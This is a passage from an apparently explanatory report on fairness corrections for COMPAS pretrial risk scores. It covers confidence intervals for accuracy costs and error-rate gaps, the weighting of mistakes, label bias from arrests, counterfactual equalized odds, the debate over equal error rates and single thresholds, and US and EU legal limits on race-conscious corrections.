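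These conclusions depend little on the assumed split. The ordinary intervals would be 5.1 times as wide with an 80/20 split and 3.5 times as wide with a 90/10 split. Even then, the reject option's cost with logistic regression would be 1.2 ± 1.5 points.

Increasing the number of runs from 100 to 10,000 also barely helps, reducing the factor only from 0.66 to 0.65. Under Nadeau and Bengio's assumption, an unlimited number of splits would give the same precision as testing one fixed model once on all 5,278 people.

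Nadeau and Bengio tested the correction on the task of identifying letters of the alphabet. They drew 300 examples from a set of 20,000, compared two simple classifiers, and repeated this 500 times. Each statistical test was designed to reject a true hypothesis 10% of the time. The uncorrected test rejected it much more often, while the corrected test rejected it about 10% of the time or slightly less. They also found that using more than 15 runs added little to a test's ability to detect a real difference.

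Weka, an open-source machine learning toolkit, can apply the correction with *PairedStatsCorrected*, but the ratio is easy to invert because the documentation describes the input `testTrainRatio` as the "train/test ratio". The formula needs test size divided by training size, which is 0.43 for a 70/30 train/test split. Entering 2.33 instead would make the intervals 2.3 times too wide.

### Comparing the two models on the same people

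Treating the two models as independent makes the intervals in the table wider than necessary. Both models label the same people, so a test set with many hard cases lowers the accuracy of both but has much less effect on the difference between them. People who get the same label from both models don't affect the difference, so a *paired* comparison uses only the people whose labels changed.

Of the 627 labels that the equalized odds lottery changes on ProPublica's counts, about 420 go from right to wrong and 207 from wrong to right. That is a net loss of 213 correct labels among 6,150 people, or 3.5 points. The standard error of that cost is

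√(changed labels − net loss²/people) / people = √(627 − 213²/6,150) / 6,150

which is 0.40 points, so the cost is 3.5 ± 0.8 points. Treating the two sets of labels as independent would give ±1.7. Getting the same improvement by collecting more data would take more than four times as many defendants.

McNemar's test, a standard test, uses the same counts. If the correction had no effect on accuracy, a changed label would be as likely to go from right to wrong as from wrong to right. A split of 420 to 207 is far too uneven to be due to chance.

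The ±0.8 interval leaves out the uncertainty in the lottery's probabilities, which were estimated from the same 6,150 people. Refitting them on a new sample of this size would probably widen the interval only slightly. Fitting the correction on about 1,000 people would widen it more, and an occasional very bad fit would widen it a great deal.

Pairing narrows the interval most when a correction changes few labels. Counterfactual averaging with logistic regression probably changes about 4% of labels. In a test set of 1,580 people, a paired 95% interval for the loss in accuracy would be about ±1.0 percentage points, and an unpaired one about ±3.3.

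To combine pairing with repeated runs, a team should:

1. Score both models on the same test people in each run and record the difference in accuracy.
2. Take the mean and the SD of those differences.
3. Multiply that SD by √(1/J + n_test/n_train) to get the standard error of the mean cost.

Arévalo and Oliva do not report the SD of the differences, and it can't be calculated from the two models' separate SDs. As a rough estimate, if the reject option changes about 10% of labels and its fitted settings never vary, it would lower accuracy with logistic regression by about 1.2 ± 0.9 points. On the same basis, averaging would lower accuracy by 0.1 ± 0.5 points. The reject option's settings do vary, so its true interval must be wider. It probably does reduce accuracy on these data, but showing this would require the results of the individual runs.

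### How far to trust the corrected interval

The correction assumes that a model's errors don't depend on which people were in the training set, which is never exactly true. If the real correlation between runs is higher than the value the correction assumes, the corrected interval is still too narrow. This risk is greater for models that change a lot between training samples, such as a single large decision tree.

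No formula is likely to remove this problem completely. Bengio and Grandvalet (2004) studied a related procedure in *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation*. K-fold cross-validation divides the data into K parts and tests on each part once after training on the others. They proved that no estimator of the variance of its result is unbiased for every kind of data. Estimates that ignore the overlap between training and test parts can be far too low.

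In *Constructing Confidence Intervals for "the" Generalization Error*, Schulz-Kümpel, Fischer and colleagues (2024) tested how often nominal 95% intervals from 13 methods contain the true value. They mostly used artificial datasets with millions of rows. They drew 500 samples from each dataset, calculated an interval from every sample, and compared it with the model's error on 100,000 other rows. Nadeau and Bengio's corrected interval has no theoretical guarantee, but it passed the first screening, which removed methods whose intervals contained the true value less than 85% of the time on average or were extremely wide.

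Nadeau and Bengio also propose a more conservative method, which did very well in that study on samples of 100 and 500. It splits the data into two halves at random and runs the whole experiment separately on each. No one appears in both halves, so the difference between their results gives an unbiased estimate of the variance for an experiment on half the data. Repeating this with 5 to 10 random splits makes the estimate more stable. On the COMPAS data, each half would have about 2,640 people, so the method would tend to overstate the uncertainty of an experiment on all of them. Its main disadvantage is computing time, which is a small concern with models this simple.

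*Cross-validation Confidence Intervals for Test Error* (2020) offers another method. The team splits the defendants into ten parts and tests each part once, taking the people used to train the model and the people used to fit the fairness correction from the other nine. It records whether the correction made each person's label better, worse or no different, and calculates an ordinary standard error from those 5,278 values. If the correction changes 10% of labels, the interval is about ±0.9 points. The paper proves that the interval is valid in large samples for the average error of the ten models the team trained. Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues also found that the method worked very well in their tests.

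A separate test set used only once gives the simplest interval. Overlap between runs does not affect this interval, but it is wider. With 1,580 people in the test set, the estimated loss of accuracy from the lottery would be 3.5 ± 1.6 points.

Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues distinguish the error of one trained model from the average error of all the models that the same procedure would produce from samples of the same size. A team needs to decide which error the interval should describe before choosing a method. An agency that has already installed a corrected model needs the error of that model, while researchers comparing corrections need the average. The two are often close, but they can differ substantially for flexible models with many inputs, such as random forests. Repeated splitting also gives the accuracy of models trained on only part of the data, which tends to be slightly lower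 than that of a model trained on all of it.

### Intervals for the fairness gaps

The same correction changes the fairness results even more. Nadeau and Bengio derived the correction for averages of individual errors, so it is only approximate for the AOD, which combines averages from four groups of different sizes.

| Model | Correction | AOD | Published 95% interval | Corrected 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
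| Logistic regression | Equalized odds | −0.002 | −0.012 to +0.008 | −0.068 to +0.064 |
| | Reject option | +0.012 | −0.002 to +0.026 | −0.081 to +0.105 |
| Random forest | Equalized odds | +0.005 | −0.005 to +0.014 | −0.059 to +0.068 |
| | Reject option | +0.017 | +0.005 to +0.029 | −0.064 to +0.098 |
| XGBoost | Equalized odds | −0.004 | −0.012 to +0.004 | −0.058 to +0.050 |
| | Reject option | +0.016 | +0.006 to +0.025 | −0.046 to +0.078 |

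The corrected intervals do not support the conclusion, suggested by the published ones, that the reject option overshoots for the two tree-based models and leaves errors that favour Black defendants. After averaging, all three corrected intervals are clearly below zero, which supports the finding that averaging leaves a gap against Black defendants.

Researchers often report fairness measures without an interval. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) and *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) both object to this because such measures are noisy estimates from finite samples. They also criticise an earlier test for relying only on the normal approximation, which can fail in small groups. Dividing people by race, sex and age together quickly produces such groups.

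The usual method for one fixed rule is the bootstrap, which resamples the test set with replacement, recalculates the gap, and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. A *stratified* bootstrap resamples each subgroup separately, so none disappears by chance. Stratifying by race and outcome suits the FPR and TPR gaps because it keeps people in every group needed to calculate those rates.

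*Fairness Theatre* used 5,000 such draws for each of its 216 intervals and kept the fitted corrections fixed. Its intervals therefore reflect variation in who was in the test set, but not variation from retraining. That makes them suitable for judging a rule already in use, but too narrow for judging the method that produced it. One group had only 42 people in the test set. If 10 of them got a high-risk label, the group's rate would be 24%, with a 95% interval from about 13% to 39%.

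That calculation uses the Wilson interval, which is more reliable for small groups than the textbook formula and never goes below zero or above one. *meval* (2025), a toolbox for measuring performance in subgroups, uses it for accuracy and similar rates. The toolbox also lets the user set a minimum group size to avoid meaningless figures, but the report should list the groups left out, because they may include the people with the worst results.

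### When an interval includes zero

After equalized odds, the corrected AOD intervals for all three models include zero, but this doesn't show that the correction made the error rates equal. The interval for logistic regression also includes a gap of 6 points in either direction, and the data are about as compatible with a gap of 3 points as with none.

Counting an interval that includes zero as a pass also makes small tests easier to pass, because their intervals are wider. With only 100 test defendants, the interval for the AOD would be about ±0.19, and uncorrected COMPAS labels, with an AOD of 0.206, would pass more than 40% of the time. A vendor could therefore improve its chance of passing by testing on fewer people.

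*Equivalence testing* reverses the burden of proof. The team first decides how large a gap it would tolerate, then calculates a 90% interval for the gap. The rule passes only if the whole interval lies within the tolerated range. A rule whose true gap is at or beyond a limit then has at most a 5% chance of passing. A small test now makes passing harder, because its interval is wide.

Suppose a county tolerates an AOD of up to 0.05 in either direction, the range that AIF360's reject option search uses by default. After equalized odds, the corrected 90% interval is −0.057 to +0.054 for logistic regression and −0.049 to +0.058 for the random forest, so both fail. XGBoost narrowly passes, as the lower end of its interval is −0.0495. All three would pass with a tolerance of 0.06, so a county should choose its tolerance before it sees the results.

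A pass here would apply only to the average over many fitted rules. With 1,580 test defendants, a single rule with a true AOD of zero would have only about a 28% chance of passing at a tolerance of 0.05. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 3,400 test defendants.

A county that tests the FPR and TPR gaps separately and requires both to pass needs even more defendants in its test set, because each gap depends on only about half of them.

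The same reasoning applies to a claim that a correction does not reduce accuracy. The unpaired result for averaging with logistic regression, 0.1 ± 2.5 points, does not support such a claim because it is consistent with a loss of 2.6 points, about a fifth of the model's advantage over always guessing "no re-arrest". A county willing to lose at most 1 point should check that the upper end of the 90% interval is below 1. The paired estimate of 0.1 ± 0.5 would easily meet this condition, which is another reason to measure the accuracy loss within each run.

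### Errors no interval covers

All of these intervals reflect uncertainty from which defendants happen to be in the sample. They assume that the records are correct and that new defendants come from the same population as those in the sample.

The first assumption can fail badly, as it did when ProPublica kept people past the cutoff. On the published file, COMPAS beats always guessing "no re-arrest" by 10.4 points, with a paired 95% interval of 8.9 to 12.0 points. On the corrected file, the margin is 2.1 points, far below that interval. Adding more people in the same faulty way would have narrowed the interval around the wrong value.

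The second assumption fails when another county uses the results. No way of resampling Broward County's records can show how much the loss of accuracy would differ in the other county. That county can estimate this, at least for the people its judges released, by applying the finished rule to its own past defendants and calculating a paired interval from the results.

### What a report should state

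The following items would let a reader recalculate the interval for an accuracy cost and judge what it covers:

- the file, outcome column and coding of race, with the number of people in the training, fitting and test parts
- the number of runs, and what changed between them
- the accuracy of always guessing "no re-arrest" on the same test people
- the mean cost and the SD of the cost across runs, calculated within each run
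- the formula for the interval, and whether it concerns one fixed rule or the method in general
- the number of labels that went from right to wrong and from wrong to right, by race
- the FPR and TPR gaps separately, with their signs and an interval for each
- any tolerated gap or loss, and the date the team chose it

A file with one row per run would be even better, because readers could check for bad fits and compare any two corrections run by run.

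The main result of a single test can be reported in two sentences, as in this report for the ProPublica example: "The correction changed 627 of 6,150 labels, making about 420 wrong and 207 right, and lowered accuracy by 3.5 points (95% interval 2.7 to 4.3). The interval is paired, treats the fitted probabilities as fixed, and was computed on the same data used to fit them."

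## What an accuracy figure leaves out

Accuracy weights all wrong labels equally. If the county detains everyone labeled high-risk, a false alarm jails someone who would not have been re-arrested, and a missed re-arrest frees someone who is later arrested again. Most people would consider one of these mistakes worse, but they disagree about which.

Equal weights are often a software default rather than a deliberate choice. *Machine Learning Fairness in Justice Systems* (2020) notes that scikit-learn, a popular Python library, gives every class a weight of 1 unless the user changes it, and that keeping the default is itself a value judgement.

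### Weighing one mistake against the other

Baumann's doctoral thesis, *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), shows with an example how far the weights can move a decision. The example uses a logistic regression on ProPublica's records and assumes that the county detains everyone above a threshold. Each correct decision earns 1 point, and each mistake loses either 1 or 10 points.

| Points for a needless detention | Points for a missed re-arrest | Best threshold | Share detained | Accuracy |
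|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | 0.50 | 39% | 68% |
| −10 | −1 | 0.85 | 6% | 59% |
| −1 | −10 | 0.15 | 96% | 49% |

(The last two columns are approximate, calculated from the base rates and predictive values in the thesis.)

In the second row, detaining a person who would have no new arrest scores −10 and releasing them scores +1, a difference of 11. For a person who would be arrested again, the difference is 2. The best threshold is therefore 11/(11 + 2), or 0.85. In the third row the two differences are swapped, so the best threshold is 2/(2 + 11), or 0.15.

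Going from the first row to the second lowers accuracy by about 9 points, roughly twice the largest loss that Arévalo and Oliva measured on these data. A county that holds the second row's values should still prefer that row. The third row's values lead to detaining 96% of defendants, and a county that finds this unacceptable has learned that it doesn't hold those values.

The threshold also affects how fair the model looks. At 0.85, 92% of high-risk labels are correct, both for white defendants and for everyone else. At 0.15, 42% are correct for white defendants and 50% for everyone else. Baumann concludes that a model can pass or fail Northpointe's test of equal predictive value depending only on how the county weighs its mistakes.

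Awarding a point for a correct detention is a choice too. *Learning Optimal Fair Policies* (2018) subtracts one point for every detention, even if the person would have been arrested again. Releasing someone earns a point if they have no new arrest and loses θ points if they do. The best policy is then to detain people whose probability of a new arrest is above 2/(1 + θ). With θ = 1 the county should detain nobody, and the threshold falls to 0.5 only when θ reaches 3.

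*Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (Wu, Blume and Yeung, 2025) proposes minimising a weighted sum of errors while keeping the gap in false negative rates between groups within a small tolerance. A county using this method would at least have to write down its weights. But if a "negative" is a low-risk label, the method does not limit the gap in false positive rates, which matters most to people who fear needless detention.

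### The cost in violent crime and detention

Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, measured the downside of fairness rules in units that county officials can understand. They used ProPublica's records on 3,377 Black and white defendants to predict new arrests for violent crime within two years. They trained a logistic regression that did not use race on 70% of the defendants, tested it on the other 30%, and repeated this with 100 random splits.

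Each rule in the comparison detained 30% of defendants, about the share that COMPAS rates medium or high risk. The reference rule applied one threshold to everyone, which prevents as much violent crime as possible for a given number of detentions if the risk estimates are right. The other rules set separate thresholds for each group to meet a fairness standard.

| Standard | Share of detainees whom the single threshold would release | Increase in violent crime by released defendants |
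|---|---|---|
| Equal detention rates | 17% | 9% |
| Equal false positive rates | 14% | 7% |
| Equal detention rates among people with similar numbers of prior convictions | 10% | 4% |

The single threshold detained 40% of Black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Among defendants with no violent re-arrest, the shares were 32% and 14%.

An accuracy figure would make the change look small. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) reports that about 21% of Black defendants and 12% of white defendants in the county have a violent re-arrest. At those rates, out of every 1,000 defendants, the single threshold would release about 63 who go on to have a violent re-arrest, and equal false positive rates would raise that number to about 67. The county would also detain 42 people whom it would otherwise release, and release 42 others in their place. Since the number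 of detentions is fixed, the 4 extra missed re-arrests come with 4 extra needless detentions, so accuracy falls by slightly less than 1 percentage point.

The same change can be described as a loss of less than 1 point of accuracy, a 7% rise in violent crime, or a different outcome for 84 people per 1,000. All three descriptions are fair, and a county should see all of them.

The 7% is also quite uncertain. Corbett-Davies and colleagues give no margin of error, but with 3,377 people, chance alone would make it roughly 6 points either way. The figure probably overstates the crime that pretrial detention prevents, because it counts two years of arrests and few people wait that long in jail for a trial. However, the test only required equal false positive rates. Full equalized odds also requires equal true positive rates, so its figure would probably be higher.

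### Arrests are an imperfect record of crime

A county wants to know who will commit a crime, but the data record who was rearrested. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (2021) notes that racial minorities tend to face a higher risk of arrest, especially for drug and traffic offences, so two people equally likely to reoffend may not be equally likely to be rearrested. Researchers call this *label bias*. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) argues that COMPAS is an unbiased measure of re-arrest, and attributes its bias as a measure of reoffending to the human decision to use re-arrest as a stand-in.

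A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose both groups really reoffended at a rate of 51.4%, the re-arrest rate for Black defendants in ProPublica's published file, but police caught every Black reoffender and only 77% of white ones. Suppose too that the white reoffenders police missed had the same mix of COMPAS labels as those they caught.

Among white defendants who truly did not reoffend, COMPAS's false positive rate would then be 16% instead of 23%. The gap between Black and white defendants would be 29 points instead of 21. A high-risk label would be right for 77% of white defendants and 63% of Black defendants, so Northpointe's defence would fail as well. The equalized odds lottery, fitted to arrests, would show no gap in false positive rates, but a real gap of about 6 points would remain.

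Nobody knows the true ratio; 77% is the value at which policing would explain the whole difference in base rates. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (2020) systematically calculates how much label bias would be enough to overturn a finding about fairness, and applies the method to COMPAS. A county could do the same and ask its own police and defence lawyers whether that much bias is believable.

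Corbett-Davies and Goel say there is no easy solution, but that practitioners often predict arrests for violent crime, which researchers believe are less prone to this bias. That seems sensible for bail, where violence is the main worry. But violent re-arrests are so rare that COMPAS may predict them no more accurately than always guessing "no" would.

### Predicting what would happen after release

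Detention also affects the recorded outcome. Someone in jail has little chance of a new arrest, so a high-risk person whom a judge detains can be recorded as not rearrested, which makes a correct high-risk label look like a false positive. If judges detain one group more readily, detention distorts the groups' error rates by different amounts.

*Fairness in Risk Assessment Instruments* (Mishler, Kennedy and Chouldechova, 2021) proposes a correction to achieve *counterfactual equalized odds*, which compares error rates using the outcome each person would have had under one fixed decision. For bail, that decision is release, so the false positive rate is the share labelled high-risk among people who would not have been arrested again if released, whether or not the court released them.

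They explain the problem with a school that assigns tutors to students at risk of failing. Without a tutor, 40% of minority students and 20% of majority students would fail. The school already tutors 60% of the minority students in need and 40% of the majority students in need. A tutored student who passes looks the same in the records as one who never needed help. If tutoring rescues half of those who would otherwise fail, an instrument with equal error rates on recorded outcomes would identify about 59% of the minority students in need and 66% of the majority students in need. If the school then tutored only the students the instrument flagged, the share of minority students in need who got a tutor would fall slightly, from 60% to about 59%.

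The correction itself is the same lottery with four probabilities that Hardt and colleagues proposed. The difference lies in estimating the error rates, which takes one model of re-arrest among people who were free and another of who gets detained. It rests on three assumptions:

- One defendant's detention does not affect whether another has a new arrest.
- Every kind of defendant has some chance of release. If courts never release people with a certain record, the data cannot show what such people would do.
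- Nothing outside the data influences both the judge's decision and the chance of re-arrest.

The last assumption is hard to believe for ProPublica's records. Mishler and colleagues had only race, sex, age band, number of prior crimes, the degree of the charge and the COMPAS label, while a judge also hears from the lawyers. The records also don't show who was released before trial, so the researchers counted anyone who left jail within three days of arrest as released, which gave 3,645 releases among 5,278 people. They present the result as an illustration and decline to draw strong conclusions about COMPAS.

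Allowing gaps of 5 points, their correction changed 9% of all labels. The share of wrong labels rose from 36% to 39%, with a 95% interval for the increase of 1 to 4 points. This is close to the 2.6 points that an ordinary lottery with the same tolerance loses on ProPublica's counts. The counterfactual false positive rate fell from 43% to 39% for Black defendants and rose from 24% to 42% for white defendants, so most of the equality came from more false alarms among white defendants. (The table of results seems to have swapped its two rows of gaps. The rates for each group imply original gaps of 19 points in false positives and 23 in missed re-arrests.)

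The counterfactual rates for COMPAS are close to the ordinary ones, but this is weak evidence that detention has little effect, because someone who leaves jail on the fourth day counts as detained and still has most of two years to be arrested again. A county with proper release records could run a much better test.

The same paper also tested the correction on data from a child welfare hotline. It came close to labelling everyone low risk when false positives were weighted more than 1.5 times as heavily as false negatives, and it labelled everyone high risk when false negatives were weighted more than twice as heavily as false positives.

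### Equal error rates or one standard for everyone

The main objection to requiring equal error rates is that the rates depend on more than how a county treats people. A false positive rate averages over everyone above the threshold, including those far above it, so it depends on how many high-risk people each group contains. Economists call this *infra-marginality*. Two groups that face the same threshold will usually have different error rates, even with perfect estimates of risk.

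Corbett-Davies and Goel illustrate the consequence with estimated risks of violent re-arrest in Broward County. Suppose the right threshold is 25%, which means society would detain four people at that risk to prevent one violent crime. Equalizing false positive rates with the least loss of utility would require thresholds of 17% for white defendants and 31% for Black defendants. (The paper prints these the other way round, which must be a slip, since a lower threshold for Black defendants would widen the gap and they go on to write that white defendants face too strict a standard.) Courts would then detain a white defendant with a 20% risk and release a Black defendant with a 30% risk.

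Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that setting separate risk thresholds by race can hurt both groups. White defendants are detained at risks too low to justify it. If most violence happens within a community, Black residents bear most of the crimes committed by Black defendants the county should have detained. The second point assumes that detention is equally harmful to everyone. They acknowledge that detaining Black defendants might do more social harm, which could justify separate thresholds.

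They also show that a lower false positive rate does not always mean better treatment. They gradually made the risk scores for Black defendants less informative until the false positive rates matched. The original scores ranked a Black defendant who was re-arrested above one who was not 76% of the time. The altered scores did so only 57% of the time, and guessing would achieve 50%. In another example, police start arresting more Black residents for minor drug offences, and the courts release them because they pose little risk of violence. The false positive rate for Black defendants falls, even though the policy has harmed them.

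However, using the same threshold for everyone does not rule out discrimination. Corbett-Davies and colleagues imagine an official who wants to release every white defendant and detains anyone with a risk score above 30%. In both groups, 20% of people reoffend. The official carefully sorts Black defendants into risks of 10%, 20% and 40%, but ignores white defendants' records and scores them all at 20%. The scores are calibrated, but only Black defendants can score above 30%, so only they are detained.

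The case for equal error rates starts with the people who are mislabeled. Black defendants who would have had no new arrest are more likely to get a high-risk label than white defendants who would have had none, and the fact that other people with similar records reoffend more often is little comfort to them. Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, describe the intuition as equal chances for people who behave alike. Mishler and colleagues argue that if judges mostly follow the label, counterfactual equalized odds makes detention about equally likely in each group among people who would have had no new arrest, which equal predictive value does not guarantee.

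Label bias is another reason to doubt the single threshold, because defendants with the same estimated risk of re-arrest may have different risks of reoffending. Under the assumptions of the earlier calculation, a 50% risk of re-arrest means a 50% risk of reoffending for a Black defendant and 65% for a white one. A single threshold would then hold Black defendants to a stricter standard. This is a better argument for separate thresholds than the raw gap in error rates, since it also indicates how far apart they should be. But it supports treating defendants with equal risks of reoffending equally, which would equalize error rates only by coincidence.

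Philosophers have argued both sides. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) opposes equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness and derives the threshold from how the decision maker values the four possible outcomes. It also points out that missed re-arrests put people other than defendants at risk. Penn and Patty reply, in effect, that the standard measures cannot settle such questions because they don't specify whose errors matter or how the harm grows with each mistake.

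They propose resolving the conflict between equal error rates and equal predictive value by varying the consequences. If people respond to incentives, a government could equalize the error rates and then attach different consequences to the same label in each group until both groups offend at the same rate. The mathematics may be right, but a court that openly set a harsher penalty for one race would have a much larger fairness problem than before.

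Whichever standard a county adopts, it should count the mistakes by group before and after the correction. *Fairness Theatre* does this for six corrections at an Ontario college and finds that they moved errors between groups without consistently reducing the disparities. Two of the corrections favoured students who were already advantaged, because the researchers' code used group size to identify the disadvantaged group. In the COMPAS data, the same method would class white defendants as disadvantaged because they are the smaller group.

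### Deciding by lottery

The label version of equalized odds can give different labels to two white defendants with the same record and the same low score, because the software drew different random numbers. On ProPublica's counts, a county that jailed everyone with a high-risk label would randomly detain about 221 white defendants who had no new arrest, and it could not point to anything they had done as the reason.

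*Enforcing Group Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2022), reprinted in Baumann's thesis, proves a related result about rules that make each kind of label right equally often in every group. In every group but one, the best such rule must release someone while detaining a lower-risk person from the same group. The proof does not cover equalized odds, but randomly changing labels has the same effect whenever it relabels someone with a COMPAS score of 1 as high risk and leaves someone in the same group with a 4 labeled low risk.

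Lotteries are an accepted way to share something scarce among people with equal claims, but defendants with different scores don't have equal claims to release. Defenders of randomized labels can fairly answer that ordinary labels are partly arbitrary too, since many change when the model is retrained on a new sample. But that is a reason to improve the model rather than make its labels more arbitrary.

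A county can avoid most of the problem by correcting scores instead of labels. Corbett-Davies and colleagues prove that when scores are continuous and only the false positive rates must match, no randomized rule does better than a fixed threshold for each group. The county could also refuse to move anyone from low risk to high risk, though some of the gap would remain.

### Using race at the moment of decision

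A U.S. county that uses equalized odds or the reject option treats individuals differently by race, which is presumptively suspect under the equal protection clause of the Fourteenth Amendment. The county would have to show that its use of race is narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest.

When Corbett-Davies and Goel described the law in 2018, race-conscious university admissions were the leading example of a use of race that courts could allow. In June 2023 the Supreme Court ruled against the admissions programmes of Harvard and the University of North Carolina in *Students for Fair Admissions*. It found their goals too vague for a court to measure and held that race may not count against any applicant. The reject option explicitly counts race against white defendants near the threshold. Wu and colleagues discuss the criticism that any group fairness rule is "latent affirmative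 action", and since the 2023 ruling that description is a legal problem as well as a political one.

The Court ruled on admissions and did not consider risk scores. It did say that it had accepted, in other cases, an interest in remedying specific, identified discrimination that broke the law. A county could probably defend its correction more easily by tying it to proven discrimination in its own arrests than by pointing to a gap in error rates.

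*State v. Loomis*, the best-known case on COMPAS, offers limited help in judging corrections for race. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS at sentencing, as long as the score did not determine the sentence and came with written warnings, including one about possible racial disparities. Eric Loomis also objected to the use of gender, which the court accepted because it made the assessment more accurate. Corbett-Davies and Goel show how it can do so with data from Broward County, where women with a COMPAS score of 7 are rearrested about as often as men with a score of 5. The corrections for race make predictions less accurate, so the court's reasoning about gender counts against them. Loomis argued from due process, and the court did not rule on equal protection.

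Federal pressure to correct disparities has weakened. *Disparate impact* law forbids some practices that harm one group without justification, even if nobody intended the harm. Most of it comes from employment and housing statutes rather than the Constitution, although some states, including Illinois and California, go further. In April 2025, Executive Order 14281 told federal agencies to give such cases low priority. In December 2025, the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which covers bodies that receive federal money, including many courts and police forces. Neither step changed the statutes or state law. A county now faces less federal risk if it leaves a disparity alone, and more risk if it uses race to correct it.

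Counterfactual averaging is easier to defend in court because it applies one formula to everyone and the county doesn't need to know a defendant's race. The county's lawyers could compare it to a model that leaves race out. Opponents could reply that the model was trained on data that included race and that the county chose the method for its effect on racial groups. No American appellate court appears to have ruled on any of the three corrections.

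The European Union's AI Act regulates the instruments themselves. Since 2 February 2025, it has banned systems that predict solely from profiling or personality traits whether a person will commit a crime. The ban does not cover systems that support a human assessment already based on objective, verifiable facts linked to a crime. Other tools that police and similar authorities use to assess the risk of reoffending count as high-risk, and their suppliers must examine the data for bias, provide for human oversight and state each tool's accuracy in its instructions. The Act sets no limit on gaps in error rates between groups.

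The Act originally applied those duties from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until 2 December 2027 at the latest, so a supplier should check the current consolidated text for the date.

The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lets suppliers of high-risk systems process data on race when that is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, but they must delete the data once they have corrected the bias. This rule suits a correction made during development, such as averaging, but fits badly with equalized odds or the reject option, which need the race of every new defendant for as long as the system is in use.
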